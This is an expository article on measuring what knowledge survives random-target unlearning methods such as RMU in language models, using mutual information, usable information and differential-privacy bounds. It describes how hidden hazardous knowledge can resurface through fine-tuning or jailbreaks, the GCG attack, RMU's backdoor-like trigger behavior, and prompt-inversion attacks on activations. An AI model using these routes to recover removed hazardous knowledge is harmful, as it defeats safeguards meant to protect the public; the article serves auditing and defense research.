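# Measuring the Information That Remains After Representation-Scrambling Unlearning

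## How random-target unlearning works and the terms needed to measure it

Machine unlearning removes selected knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Developers want to remove private data, copyrighted text and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Large language models learn from trillions of words, so retraining one without the unwanted text is too expensive to be practical. Researchers therefore look for cheaper ways to change the trained model.

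Random-target unlearning, or scrambling, is a family of methods that fine-tune a model (train it a little further) until text on the unwanted subject produces internal values close to a random vector, while other text produces the same values as before. The best-known form is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced together with a test of hazardous knowledge. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, RMU cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

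Once a model has mostly stopped answering questions on a subject, its scores cannot show whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden, because a model that has lost a fact and a model that can no longer retrieve it both score at chance. Papers led by Dang Huu-Tien have described RMU both ways. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues presented RMU as erasing the unwanted knowledge and keeping it from resurfacing under attack. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) concluded that such methods "hide rather than erase" it. The knowledge often returns after a little further training, which favors the later description.

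Residual information is what someone can still learn about the targeted knowledge from the model after unlearning. The term is useful only if one specifies who is doing the learning and whether they learn from the model's activations or its weights.

### The RMU objective

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Zephyr-7B has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each token separately. A token's vector after a given layer is called its activation, or representation, at that layer. The model uses the last activation to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

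RMU needs two sets of text. The forget set covers the knowledge to remove. For biology, Li and colleagues used the PubMed papers from which they had generated test questions, and for cybersecurity they used passages from GitHub. The retain set is text on which the model should stay the same, and for this they used Wikipedia articles. They had also collected retain texts closer to biology and cybersecurity, but unlearning worked better when the forget and retain sets differed clearly.

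1. Draw a vector u whose entries are random numbers between 0 and 1, and rescale it to length 1. This happens once, and u stays fixed from then on.
2. Multiply u by a chosen number c. The result, c·u, is the target.
3. Run forget-set text through the model, take the activations h(x) at one chosen layer ℓ, and compute their squared distance from c·u.
4. Run retain-set text through the model and through a frozen copy of the original, and compute the squared distance between the new activations h(x) and the old ones h₀(x).
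5. Add the two distances, with a weight α on the retain part, and adjust the model to make the sum smaller. Repeat for a few hundred batches of text.

As a formula, with E for the average over texts and their tokens, the loss is

L = E_forget ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Li and colleagues chose ℓ = 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1200 for Zephyr-7B, and ℓ = 15, c = 300 and α = 350 for the larger Yi-34B.

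Training changes only the MLPs in layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ, so 29 of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers are unchanged. Layers before the edited ones still compute the same activations on forget-set text, and layers after them keep their original weights and any knowledge stored in them. The baseline for "residual information in the weights" is therefore high, whatever the activations at layer 7 look like.

Li and colleagues adopted the random target after first releasing a method called CUT, which pushed activations in a meaningful direction. That direction was the difference between the model's activations on "You are a novice at" a topic and on "You are an expert at" it. In further experiments, they found that the direction hardly mattered. CUT worked because it made the activations on hazardous text very long, and a random vector of the same length worked equally well.

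To explain why a long, fixed vector ruins the answers, Dang and colleagues assume that a model well unlearned with RMU turns every forget-set token into c·u + ε, the fixed vector plus a small random error. The later layers then receive almost the same input for every question, and the logits scatter around values unrelated to the question. Consistent with this, when the team ran 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions through RMU models and the original, the highest logit at each generated token tended to be lower in the RMU models. The same assumption explains a result Li and colleagues got with GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for a string of characters that gets the model to answer. GCG broke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. If the activation barely depends on the prompt, the gradient is close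 to zero and can't guide the search.

The analysis above treats ε as noise. This is convenient for studying logits, but it assumes that ε carries no information about the question, which is what a measurement of residual information has to test. If ε does vary with the question's content, it may contain the missing knowledge, and the residual information in the activations at layer ℓ is exactly what ε carries.

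### Other targets

Later variants keep the retain term and change what the forget-set activations should become.

Adaptive RMU comes from the same analysis. Dang and colleagues found that training on the forget term fails to converge when the original activations are longer than c, which makes RMU weak in middle and late layers. They replaced c with β times the original activation's length, making the target β·‖h₀(x)‖·u. The direction u is still random and fixed, but the target's length now depends on the text's original activation.

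RSV (random steering vector) is a variant of RMU that Dang and colleagues built for their robustness study. Its target is the old activation plus a fixed random vector, h₀(x) + c·v. For measurement, RSV and RMU are nearly opposites, as the mathematics below shows. The difference is easy to miss because the formulas look similar. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) even write RMU itself in RSV's form in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*.

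Chen and colleagues' own method, SRMU (December 2025), scrambles some features more than others. They compare average activations on the forget and retain sets, dimension by dimension, and build an importance map m with values up to 1. They tried three versions of the map, based respectively on the ratio, difference and product of the two averages. The target is c·(s ⊙ m), where s is a random vector of +1s and −1s and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. On Zephyr-7B, SRMU averaged 27.2% on the hazardous questions and 57.1% on MMLU, against 28.4% and 56.9% for RMU and 26.0% and 55.0% for Adaptive RMU. These gaps are small. Chen and colleagues put more weight on a harder setting, in which the retain set comes from the same field as the forget set and the two share 20 to 30% of their words. They report that the older methods collapse in this setting and SRMU still works.

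In January 2026, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues made the target meaningful again in *Beyond forgetting* by adding a concept vector w to the old activation, giving h₀(x) + c·w. They find w by training a simple classifier to separate, for example, true from false answers by their activations. With a truthfulness vector, this method, called RAd, lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the hazardous questions from 54.4% to 28.2% and raised its accuracy on one multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 39.0% to 44.9%. Its counterpart, RAb, subtracts the part of the old activation that lies along w.

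*Beyond forgetting* also explains why a random vector has to stay fixed. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Dang and colleagues prove a bound that implies a chance of less than three in a billion that a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a cosine above 0.1 with a given concept vector. A new draw at every step would pull the activations in unrelated directions, and the activations would end up aligned with the original model's. The proof assumes directions drawn evenly from the whole sphere, but RMU's u has no negative entries, and two vectors drawn that way have a cosine of about 0.75. The argument therefore fits RSV and RAd better than RMU.

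### The three benchmarks

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for hazardous knowledge. The models picked up this knowledge in pretraining, along with everything else, so there is normally no copy that never learned it.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. The task is to make a model that has learned all 200 authors forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the facts exist nowhere else, a second model can be fine-tuned without the authors to be forgotten and used as a reference model, meaning one that never had the knowledge.

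*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It scores unlearning on six criteria, including verbatim recall, factual recall and whether an outsider can detect that the text was in the training data. For the detection criterion, it compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the text.

Most studies of scrambling use WMDP, where RMU is still the method that new ones try to outperform. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports lower WMDP scores than RMU's on Zephyr-7B and Phi-1.5B. Like most such comparisons, it measures forgetting by the accuracy of the model's answers.

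### Entropy, mutual information and the data processing inequality

To ask what an activation still holds, one needs a measure that does not depend on whether the model can put it to use. Information theory supplies one. Let Y be something unknown, such as the right answer to a question drawn at random from the forget subject. Its entropy is the average uncertainty about it,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

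in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a four-way question whose options are equally likely to be right has 2. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) Now suppose someone sees Z, say the activation at layer 7. The uncertainty that remains on average is the conditional entropy H(Y|Z), and the mutual information is the difference:

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

It is zero exactly when Y and Z are independent, so that seeing Z does not change the odds on Y at all.

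For example, a fair bit passes through a channel that flips it 25% of the time. Before seeing the output, one has 1 bit of uncertainty about the input. Afterwards, the odds are 75 to 25 that the output matches the input, whichever value came out, and the entropy of a 75–25 split is 0.81 bits. The output therefore keeps 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits about the input. Someone who trusts the output is right 75% of the time, although it keeps only about a fifth of the information. Accuracy and bits are different scales, so one should not be read off the other.

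Send the output through a second channel of the same kind. The two together flip the bit 37.5% of the time, and only 0.05 bits survive. This is a case of the data processing inequality. If one computes W from Z alone, with or without added randomness, then

I(Y;W) ≤ I(Y;Z)

Processing Z cannot add information about Y. In a language model, the activations at layer ℓ determine those at every later layer, so measuring the information at layer ℓ gives an upper bound on the information in later layers and in the model's answers. This bound holds only for the activations of all tokens together, because attention moves information between tokens. The last token can have information at layer 20 that it did not have at layer 7. The bound also covers only what later layers compute about this particular input, not the facts stored in their weights, which someone could read out by other means.

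The inequality gives different results for the targets above, even though the methods that use them look similar. The table shows what information would remain at layer ℓ if training matched the target exactly.

| Method | Target for forget-set text | What the target keeps of the old activation |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | c·u | nothing |
| Adaptive RMU | β·‖h₀(x)‖·u | its length |
| SRMU | c·(s ⊙ m) | nothing, if m is computed once for all texts |
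| RSV | h₀(x) + c·v | everything |
| RAd | h₀(x) + c·w | everything |
| RAb (with c = 1) | h₀(x) minus its part along w | everything except that part |

In the ideal case, RSV and RAd preserve all the information, because adding a fixed vector can be reversed by anyone who knows the vector. Subtracting it restores the original representation, and by the inequality this subtraction cannot increase the information, so the addition cannot have reduced it. Yet in experiments by Dang and colleagues, RAd with a random vector, which is the same construction as RSV, lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP accuracy to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. A method whose ideal outcome destroys no information can therefore produce the test scores expected from complete forgetting.

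RMU's target is safer, but real training never reaches it, and a small loss can still leave a lot of information. Suppose the error ε were the old activation shrunk a thousandfold. The forget loss would be close to zero, yet multiplying ε by a thousand would recover the old activation, up to rounding. Rescaling a vector does not change its mutual information, but the squared distance that RMU minimizes depends almost entirely on scale. Mutual information also includes whatever any calculation could extract, however long it took, whereas a related measure, usable information, includes only what a specified kind of predictor can extract.

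Scrambled activations must reveal whether a text is on the forget subject, because the model has to distinguish forget-set text from other text to move only the forget-set text to c·u. Dang and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor triggered by forget-set tokens, and they found that a single such token in a harmless question could be enough to disturb the answer. If half of the tested texts are on the forget subject, the activations of a perfectly trained RMU model carry a full bit about whether each text is on the subject, and better scrambling makes the difference clearer. A claim that no information remains can therefore only be about a particular Y.

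## Choosing which information to measure

"Information about the targeted knowledge" can mean at least four quantities. X denotes the text given to the model, Z the model's activations, Y the correct answer, and M whether the text belongs to the forget set.

- **Prompt information**, I(X;Z), is what the activations reveal about the text that produced them.
- **Answer information**, I(Y;Z), is what the activations reveal about the correct answer.
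- **Membership information**, I(M;Z), is what the activations reveal about whether the text belongs to the forget set.
- **Weight information**, I(U(θ);Y), is what the weights left by an unlearning procedure U reveal about the answer.

In exact arithmetic, all three quantities that involve activations are almost surely at their maximum, even in an untrained network with random weights. This follows from an October 2025 theorem.

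### Prompt information and the injectivity theorem

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard transformer is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts always give different activations. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random weights from which training starts. The theorem covers every prompt up to a fixed length and applies to a single vector, the last token's activation at the last layer. The model computes that vector from the activations at earlier layers, so if the vector identifies the prompt, the full set of activations at any earlier layer does too.

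The proof shows that two different prompts have probability zero of producing exactly the same activations, even though several parts of a transformer discard information. Layer normalization, for example, rescales each vector and so gives almost the same output for a vector and its double. The result still holds because there are only finitely many prompts, and the activations lie in a continuous space with thousands of dimensions.

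Take two prompts s and s′, and let r(s;θ) be the last activation under weights θ. Define

h(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖²

The function h is zero exactly when the prompts collide. If every component of the network is real-analytic (near each point it equals a convergent power series), then so is h. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve in the plane has no area. One setting of the weights that separates the prompts is enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts end in different tokens, one can switch off all the layers, so that the last token's embedding passes through unchanged, and give the two tokens different embeddings. If they end in the same token, one can set a single attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ. The weights that make the two prompts collide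 therefore form a set with no volume. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the same holds for all pairs together, and weights drawn from any ordinary continuous distribution avoid collisions with probability one.

Nikolaou and colleagues also rule out the possibility that training pushes the weights onto the colliding set. They show that a step of gradient descent, θ → θ − η∇L(θ), cannot map a region with positive volume to one with zero volume. That would require the determinant of the step's Jacobian (the factor by which it locally stretches volume) to be zero throughout some region. Because the determinant is real-analytic, a single nonzero value is enough to rule this out. At all-zero weights the determinant equals (1 − η²‖w‖²)^d, where d is the length of the activation vectors and w is the difference between a uniform guess and the target distribution over next tokens. The length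 of w is below 1, so the determinant is positive there for every step size η between 0 and 1.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six trained models. They compared the last activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. The threshold for a collision was one millionth.

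The theorem assumes that the activation functions are analytic, which includes GELU but not ReLU, whose graph has a corner. It also assumes exact arithmetic and a separate learned vector for each position, as in GPT-2. Zephyr-7B encodes only relative positions. In such a model, a word repeated twice and the same word repeated three times give the same last activation unless a special start token comes first, but this exception hardly matters for exam questions. A more serious limit is that the training result covers only gradient descent on cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting the next token. RMU minimizes squared distances to a random target and to a frozen copy's activations, so the theorem as stated does not cover it.

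*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extended the result to individual layers and to any twice-differentiable loss, provided that each update almost never collapses volume to zero. An idealized version of the Adam optimizer meets this condition, but clipping, projections and low-precision updates do not. The extended result nearly covers RMU, except that RMU's frozen copy makes the loss depend on the random weights from which unlearning starts, and the proof requires everything else in the update to be independent of those weights.

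An unlearning run with plain gradient descent is a single function from starting weights to final weights. If arithmetic is exact and the components are analytic, this function's Jacobian determinant is jointly analytic in the step size and the starting weights. The determinant equals 1 at step size zero, where the weights don't change, so it can be zero only on a set of zero volume. For almost every step size, RMU therefore leaves the model injective, even though it trains toward a single point and edits only three layers.

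The random error ε between a scrambled activation and its target c·u then almost surely identifies the whole prompt. Mutual information therefore cannot distinguish a near miss from no unlearning, because forget-set activations that miss the target by a billionth could still carry all the information about the prompt and the answer. If training reached the target exactly, they would carry none.

Because real computers round numbers, scrambling can affect whether information survives. Von Strauss proved that changes to the activations cannot cause a collision as long as each change is shorter than half the smallest distance between two activations. RMU shrinks those distances by design for forget-set text. With the settings for Zephyr-7B, a typical entry of the target is about 0.09, and bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, stores numbers of that size in steps of about 0.0005. If bfloat16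 can store the target exactly, an activation that differs from it by less than half a step in every entry rounds to the target, and any information in the difference is lost. In ordinary LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or when rounding activations to 8 bits, and a small number at 4 bits.

Prompt information matters to anyone who wants to keep a prompt secret. Measuring it doesn't show whether the model contains the answer, since a model can represent a question perfectly without encoding its answer.

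### Answer information

Answer information sounds like the right quantity, but it inherits the problem. A question fixes its correct answer, and the activations fix the question, so the activations fix the answer. No uncertainty remains, H(Y|Z) = 0, and

I(Y;Z) = H(Y)

For four-way questions whose options are equally likely to be right, that is the full 2 bits. The derivation doesn't depend on training, so it also gives 2 bits for a network with random weights. Someone with unlimited computation and a good library could reconstruct the question from the activations and look up the answer, but the knowledge would come from the library.

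Linguists met this problem before unlearning researchers did. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) asked how much the language model BERT's activations reveal about grammar. They assumed that no two activations coincide, which implies that the activations contain exactly as much information about a word's part of speech as the original sentence does. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives a starker example, in which each sentence is represented only by its position in a numbered list of all sentences. These numbers have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's activations do, but they are much less useful.

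Pimentel and colleagues concluded that one should always use the strongest available probe (a small model trained to predict a property from activations), because it gives the tightest estimate of mutual information. They see no difference between a probe that reads a property from the activations and one that learns the task itself. An auditor of unlearning has to reject this advice, because a strong enough probe could supply the forbidden facts itself, and the auditor needs to know whether they come from the model or the probe.

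### Membership information

A text's content normally determines whether it belongs to the forget subject, so in exact arithmetic membership information is also at its maximum. But real observers can't use every decimal place, and scrambling can make membership easier for them to read while making the facts harder to read. A toy model with four equally likely yes-or-no questions illustrates this, using a single number as its activation, rounded to what the observer can distinguish.

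| Question | Correct answer | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set, A | yes | +1 | 5 |
| Forget set, B | no | −1 | 5 |
| Other, C | yes | +1 | +1 |
| Other, D | no | −1 | −1 |

Before unlearning, the activation gives the answer to every question but does not show whether the question is in the forget set. Afterwards, an activation of 5 shows only that the question is in the forget set. Information about the answer on the forget set therefore falls from 1 bit to 0, while information about membership, measured over all questions, rises from 0 bits to 1. An auditor who used membership information to measure knowledge would wrongly conclude that unlearning had added to the model's knowledge.

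Real models usually separate subjects before unlearning too. If each activation has a second number that marks the subject, and unlearning sends A and B to the same pair of numbers, membership information is 1 bit both before and after unlearning, although the forget-set answers are still gone.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained linear probes to separate forget-set inputs from others, and the probes still worked after every major unlearning method they tried. They define "residual knowledge" as the membership information that the original and unlearned models share. In the extended toy model, this would be a full bit even though no forget-set answer is left to read. Their score measures whether the model still recognizes the subject, not whether it knows the facts. It may still be a useful warning sign, because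 they find that it correlates with vulnerability to attacks that reconstruct the data.

### Weight information

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The correct answer, 1948, is fixed in the actual world, so it has zero entropy and nothing can carry information about it. A definition of the information that weights carry about the answer therefore has to include possible worlds in which the answer is different.

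Suppose, then, that a coin toss decides the founding year. In each world a developer trains a model on that world's text, which gives weights θ, and then applies the unlearning procedure U. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the procedure has fully removed the fact if and only if

I(U(θ);Y) = 0

Someone who receives the final weights without being told which world they come from can then do no better than guess the year. Training involves random choices, so the weights may still differ from run to run, but they must not differ predictably with the answer.

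This definition gives sensible results where answer information does not. A network with random weights scores zero, and a model that stores the year but has learned not to reveal it can score up to 1 bit. The definition also counts knowledge that does not show up in the activations. Deeb and Roger point out that probes on RMU models do not reach high accuracy, yet jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) can still extract the knowledge.

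The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. General knowledge rules out a founding date a million years ago, and no one would want unlearning to remove that knowledge. If a fact follows from others that the model is supposed to keep, the model's weights have to contain information about it.

RMU has little chance of meeting this standard. Anyone who has the unlearned model also has the layers that RMU never edited, so by the data processing inequality

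I(U(θ);Y) ≥ I(unedited layers;Y)

The left side is zero only if the unedited layers contained no information about the answer before unlearning. This is implausible because ordinary training adjusts every layer on every batch.

No one can compute the quantity directly for a large model. Only one world's model exists, and each further sample would require writing a consistent alternative corpus and training on it from scratch. Changing one date is not enough, since other pages may mention the organization's fiftieth anniversary in 1998. Even with ten models from each world, the analyst would have only twenty points in a space of billions of dimensions. Some plane almost always separates two such small groups perfectly, so finding one would not show that the answer had any effect. Deeb and Roger instead retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others. They say that high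 accuracy means the mutual information has to be high, but that accuracy near chance means only that it is "probably low".

### Usable information

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced that observer with a specified family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain size. A predictor f receives either an input x or nothing, written ∅, and returns a probability for each possible answer. The uncertainty that the best predictor in V leaves is

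H_V(Y) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

without the input, and

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

with it. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since the best value may be approached without being reached.) The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

X can be any input, including a model's activations. The family must allow a predictor to ignore its input, so the result is never negative. If V contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information.

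*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) uses encryption to show the difference between the information a text contains and the information a model can use. Its example is a model that predicts whether a text is positive or negative. Suppose that, before encryption, half of the texts are positive, each text fully determines its label, and the best classifier in V always gives the correct label a probability of 90%. Uncertainty about the label is 1 bit without the text and −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, with it, so the usable information is 0.85 bits.

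If the texts are encrypted with RSA, a standard cipher whose encryption key is public, an observer with unlimited computation can still recover them, so the mutual information remains 1 bit. The classifiers in V can do no better than a 50–50 guess on the encrypted texts, so their uncertainty stays at 1 bit and the usable information is about 0. Decrypting the texts restores the usable information to 0.85 bits.

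Decryption has therefore increased the usable information by processing the input, which the data processing inequality forbids for mutual information. The inequality holds because an observer with unlimited computing power can do any processing itself. If t is the processing and f is a predictor applied to its output, that observer can compute f(t(x)) from the original input x. An observer with limited computing power may be able to compute f but not t followed by f. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) builds a broader theory on the same point, that computation can create information for such observers.

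The same thing can happen inside a language model with much simpler processing than decryption. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b, each +1 or −1 at random, and the answer is "yes" when they are equal. Neither number alone helps predict the answer. A linear classifier can get three of the four combinations right, but only by being confidently wrong on the fourth. Its average log loss (the quantity that H_V minimizes) is never lower than that of a constant 50–50 prediction, so the usable information for linear classifiers is 0. If a later layer computes the product a·b, a linear classifier can read the answer from it perfectly, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. Unlike mutual information, usable information measured at one layer does not limit what later layers can contain about the answer, so an auditor who finds none at layer 7 still has to check the later layers.

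Usable information is also much easier to estimate. Ethayarajh and colleagues train one model on the inputs and labels, and another on the labels with an empty input. The estimate is the difference between the two models' average log losses on held-out examples. Xu and colleagues proved bounds on the error, which typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the complexity of V. Log loss also reflects changes in confidence that accuracy does not. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained text classifiers for too long, the estimates fell to their lowest level while accuracy declined only slightly, because the classifiers lost confidence in the right labels long before they began to choose wrong ones.

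The amount of information measured depends heavily on the choice of V. If scrambling shrinks the differences between activations a thousandfold, a linear classifier with unrestricted coefficients can still extract as much information as before. But if V limits the size of the coefficients, the same activations can appear to contain almost none. A report of "0.1 bits of usable information" means little unless it specifies V, including any limits on coefficient size.

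Even a simple family, such as linear classifiers, can be too powerful for a small benchmark. WMDP has 3,668 questions, and Zephyr-7B's activations have 4,096 numbers. If the 3,668 activation vectors are linearly independent, a linear classifier can fit any answers to them, including wrong ones, even if the network is untrained. If the auditor trained and tested the classifier on the same questions, the usable information would again be 2 bits for every model. The estimate is informative about the model's knowledge only if the auditor tests the classifier on facts that are not in its training data and cannot be inferred from that data.

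### Which quantity fits which purpose

Privacy covers two separate concerns. One is the user's prompt, for example when a phone runs the first layers of a model and sends the activations to a server. Prompt information is the right quantity to measure here. The practical results are as bad for privacy as the theorem suggests. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers a prompt one token at a time by searching for the token that reproduces each activation. It recovered all 100 twenty-token prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, in 28 seconds on average. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different search on ten-token prompts and raised exact recovery from 66.9% to 97.5% by allowing more steps and checking more candidate tokens. Both methods need the model's weights and the activations of every token. Both were tested on ordinary models.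 Scrambling should make recovery less tolerant of noise because it moves activations closer together, but this should not be relied on as protection, and activations should be handled as carefully as the text itself.

The other privacy concern arises when a person wants their data removed from a trained model. Membership information is relevant to whether their record was in the training data, but only in comparison with a reference model trained without the record, since any model may recognize the subject. Weight information is relevant to whether the model still holds the record's contents.

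Weight information is the right target for measuring misuse risk, because someone who downloads a model can change it as well as read its activations. Deeb and Roger make a similar point against membership tests, which estimate whether a text was in the training corpus rather than whether the model knows a particular fact. A practical measure of weight information has to limit the attacker's computation, as usable information does. The limit should match the computation available to a real attacker, who can fine-tune an open model and is therefore much stronger than an attacker limited to a linear probe on one layer.

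An auditor who has to report a number from the activations should measure usable information about the answers on held-out facts, and state the family V of predictors used. The auditor also needs the same measurement on a reference model that never learned the facts. Even an untrained network's activations contain all the information about the answer, so a probe that beats guessing does not show that knowledge remains. The evidence of remaining knowledge is the amount by which the unlearned model's result exceeds the reference model's. If there is no excess, the auditor has shown that the predictors in V find no remaining knowledge at the layers tested, but has learned little about what fine-tuning could bring back.

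## What randomized response guarantees and a fixed random target does not

Noise protects a secret only if it is drawn afresh for that secret and kept hidden from whoever reads the result. Randomized response, a survey method from the 1960s, meets both conditions, and there are proofs of how little a reader can learn from it. RMU also uses a random vector, but it doesn't draw a new one for each secret or keep the vector hidden, so those proofs don't apply to it.

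### Warner's survey

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people have evaded tax. Many of those who have will refuse to answer, or lie. Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, suggested giving each person a spinner that points to "true" with a known probability p and to "false" the rest of the time. The person spins it out of the interviewer's sight and gives a true or false answer, depending on where it points. The interviewer knows p but not where the spinner pointed, so a "yes" doesn't prove that the person evaded tax.

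The researcher can still estimate the total. If a share π of the population has evaded tax, the expected share of "yes" answers is

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

and therefore π = (λ + p − 1)/(2p − 1). With p = 0.75 and 55% of people answering "yes", the estimate is 60%.

Dividing by 2p − 1 also magnifies chance errors. Warner calculated that if half the population belongs to the sensitive group, a survey with p = 0.75 needs about 400 people for a standard error of five percentage points. A direct survey with honest answers would need about 100. At p = 0.5 the answers carry no information, however large the sample. Randomized response can still be more accurate than a direct survey when people lie. In one of Warner's examples, 60% of the population belongs to the group, and a tenth of these members deny it when asked directly. With 1,000 respondents and p = 0.7, randomizing cuts the mean squared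 error to 40% of the direct survey's.

### Local differential privacy

Local differential privacy expresses this protection as a single number, ε. Call any random procedure that turns a secret into an output a mechanism, and let Q(S|y) be the probability that the output falls in a set S when the secret is y. By the definition in Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2014), *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy*, a mechanism is ε-locally differentially private if

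Q(S|y) ≤ e^ε · Q(S|y′)

for every set S and every two secrets y and y′. Seeing the output can then change the odds between any two secrets by a factor of at most e^ε. The word "local" means that each person randomizes their own data before anyone collects it.

In Warner's survey, a "yes" is p/(1 − p) times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no. Setting this ratio to e^ε gives

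p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε)

An answer that is truthful 75% of the time therefore has ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The leakage in bits follows directly. Let the secret Y be a fair bit and Z the reported answer. Of the initial 1 bit of uncertainty, what remains once the interviewer hears Z is the binary entropy

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The answer therefore leaks I(Y;Z) = 1 − h(p) bits. At ε = 1, p is 0.731 and h(p) is 0.84, so the leak is 0.16 bits. At ε = ln 3, the leak is 0.19 bits, as it is for any channel that flips a fair bit 25% of the time.

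| ε | Probability of a true answer | Contraction factor | Leakage about a fair bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.05 | 0.002 bits |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.46 | 0.16 bits |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.1 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.19 bits |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 0.87 bits |

For secrets with more than two possible values, an ε-private mechanism can leak at most ε nats (about 1.44ε bits), as Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues (2015) note in *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints*. The overall probability of an output z is a weighted average of Q(z|y′) over all secrets y′, and each of these is at least e^−ε times Q(z|y). So Q(z|y) is at most e^ε times the overall probability of z. Mutual information is the average logarithm of the ratio of Q(z|y) to that overall probability, so it is at most ε nats.

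This bound is usually far too high. *Mutual Information Optimally Local Private Discrete Distribution Estimation* (2016) gives the exact maximum when all values of the secret are equally likely. For a four-way question at ε = 1, its formula gives 0.17 bits out of 2, compared with 1.44 from the general bound. The mechanism that reaches this maximum reports the right option 47.5% of the time and each wrong option 17.5% of the time. Trusting the report therefore raises an observer's accuracy from 25% to 47.5%, even though the report reveals less than a tenth of the information in the secret.

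The table's contraction factor measures how much closer together a mechanism brings two populations. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If 60% of one town and 40% of another have evaded tax, the distance is 0.2. With 75% truthful answers, the towns say "yes" 55% and 45% of the time, and the distance falls to 0.1. In general, randomized response multiplies the distance by

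2p − 1 = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

Every ε-private mechanism shrinks the distance at least this much. *On the Contractivity of Privacy Mechanisms* (Diaz, Sankar and Kairouz, 2018) gives a short proof. If the larger of two positive numbers is at most e^ε times the smaller, their difference is at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) times their sum. This applies to the probabilities of any one output under two secrets. Over all outputs, the probabilities sum to 2 and the differences sum to twice the distance, so the distance is at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

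Mutual information contracts faster. It is an average of KL divergences, another measure of how different two distributions are, and *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) shows that the largest possible factor for KL divergence is the square of the one above. Learning the secret exactly amounts to an average divergence of H(Y), so the mechanism's output can carry at most

I(Y;Z) ≤ ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))² · H(Y)

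At ε = ln 3 that is a quarter of the secret's entropy, whatever the secret is.

### Why the bounds hold against any later learner

The guarantee still holds if someone feeds the survey answers Z to a neural network or stores them until better computers exist, because any result W is computed from Z alone. The probability of W given the secret is an average of its probability given each possible answer, weighted by that answer's probability given the secret. If the secret changes each answer's probability by at most a factor of e^ε, it changes W's probability by at most the same factor. Privacy researchers call this closure under post-processing. It resembles the data processing inequality, but it holds for every output as well as on average.

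The guarantee of randomized response needs no assumption about the learner's computing power, unlike a measurement of usable information. The best possible guess about a fair bit is right with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), and training a larger model cannot improve on it. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) shows that randomized response is also the worst case when the secret consists of many independent bits, because no other ε-private mechanism lets an attacker guess more of them correctly.

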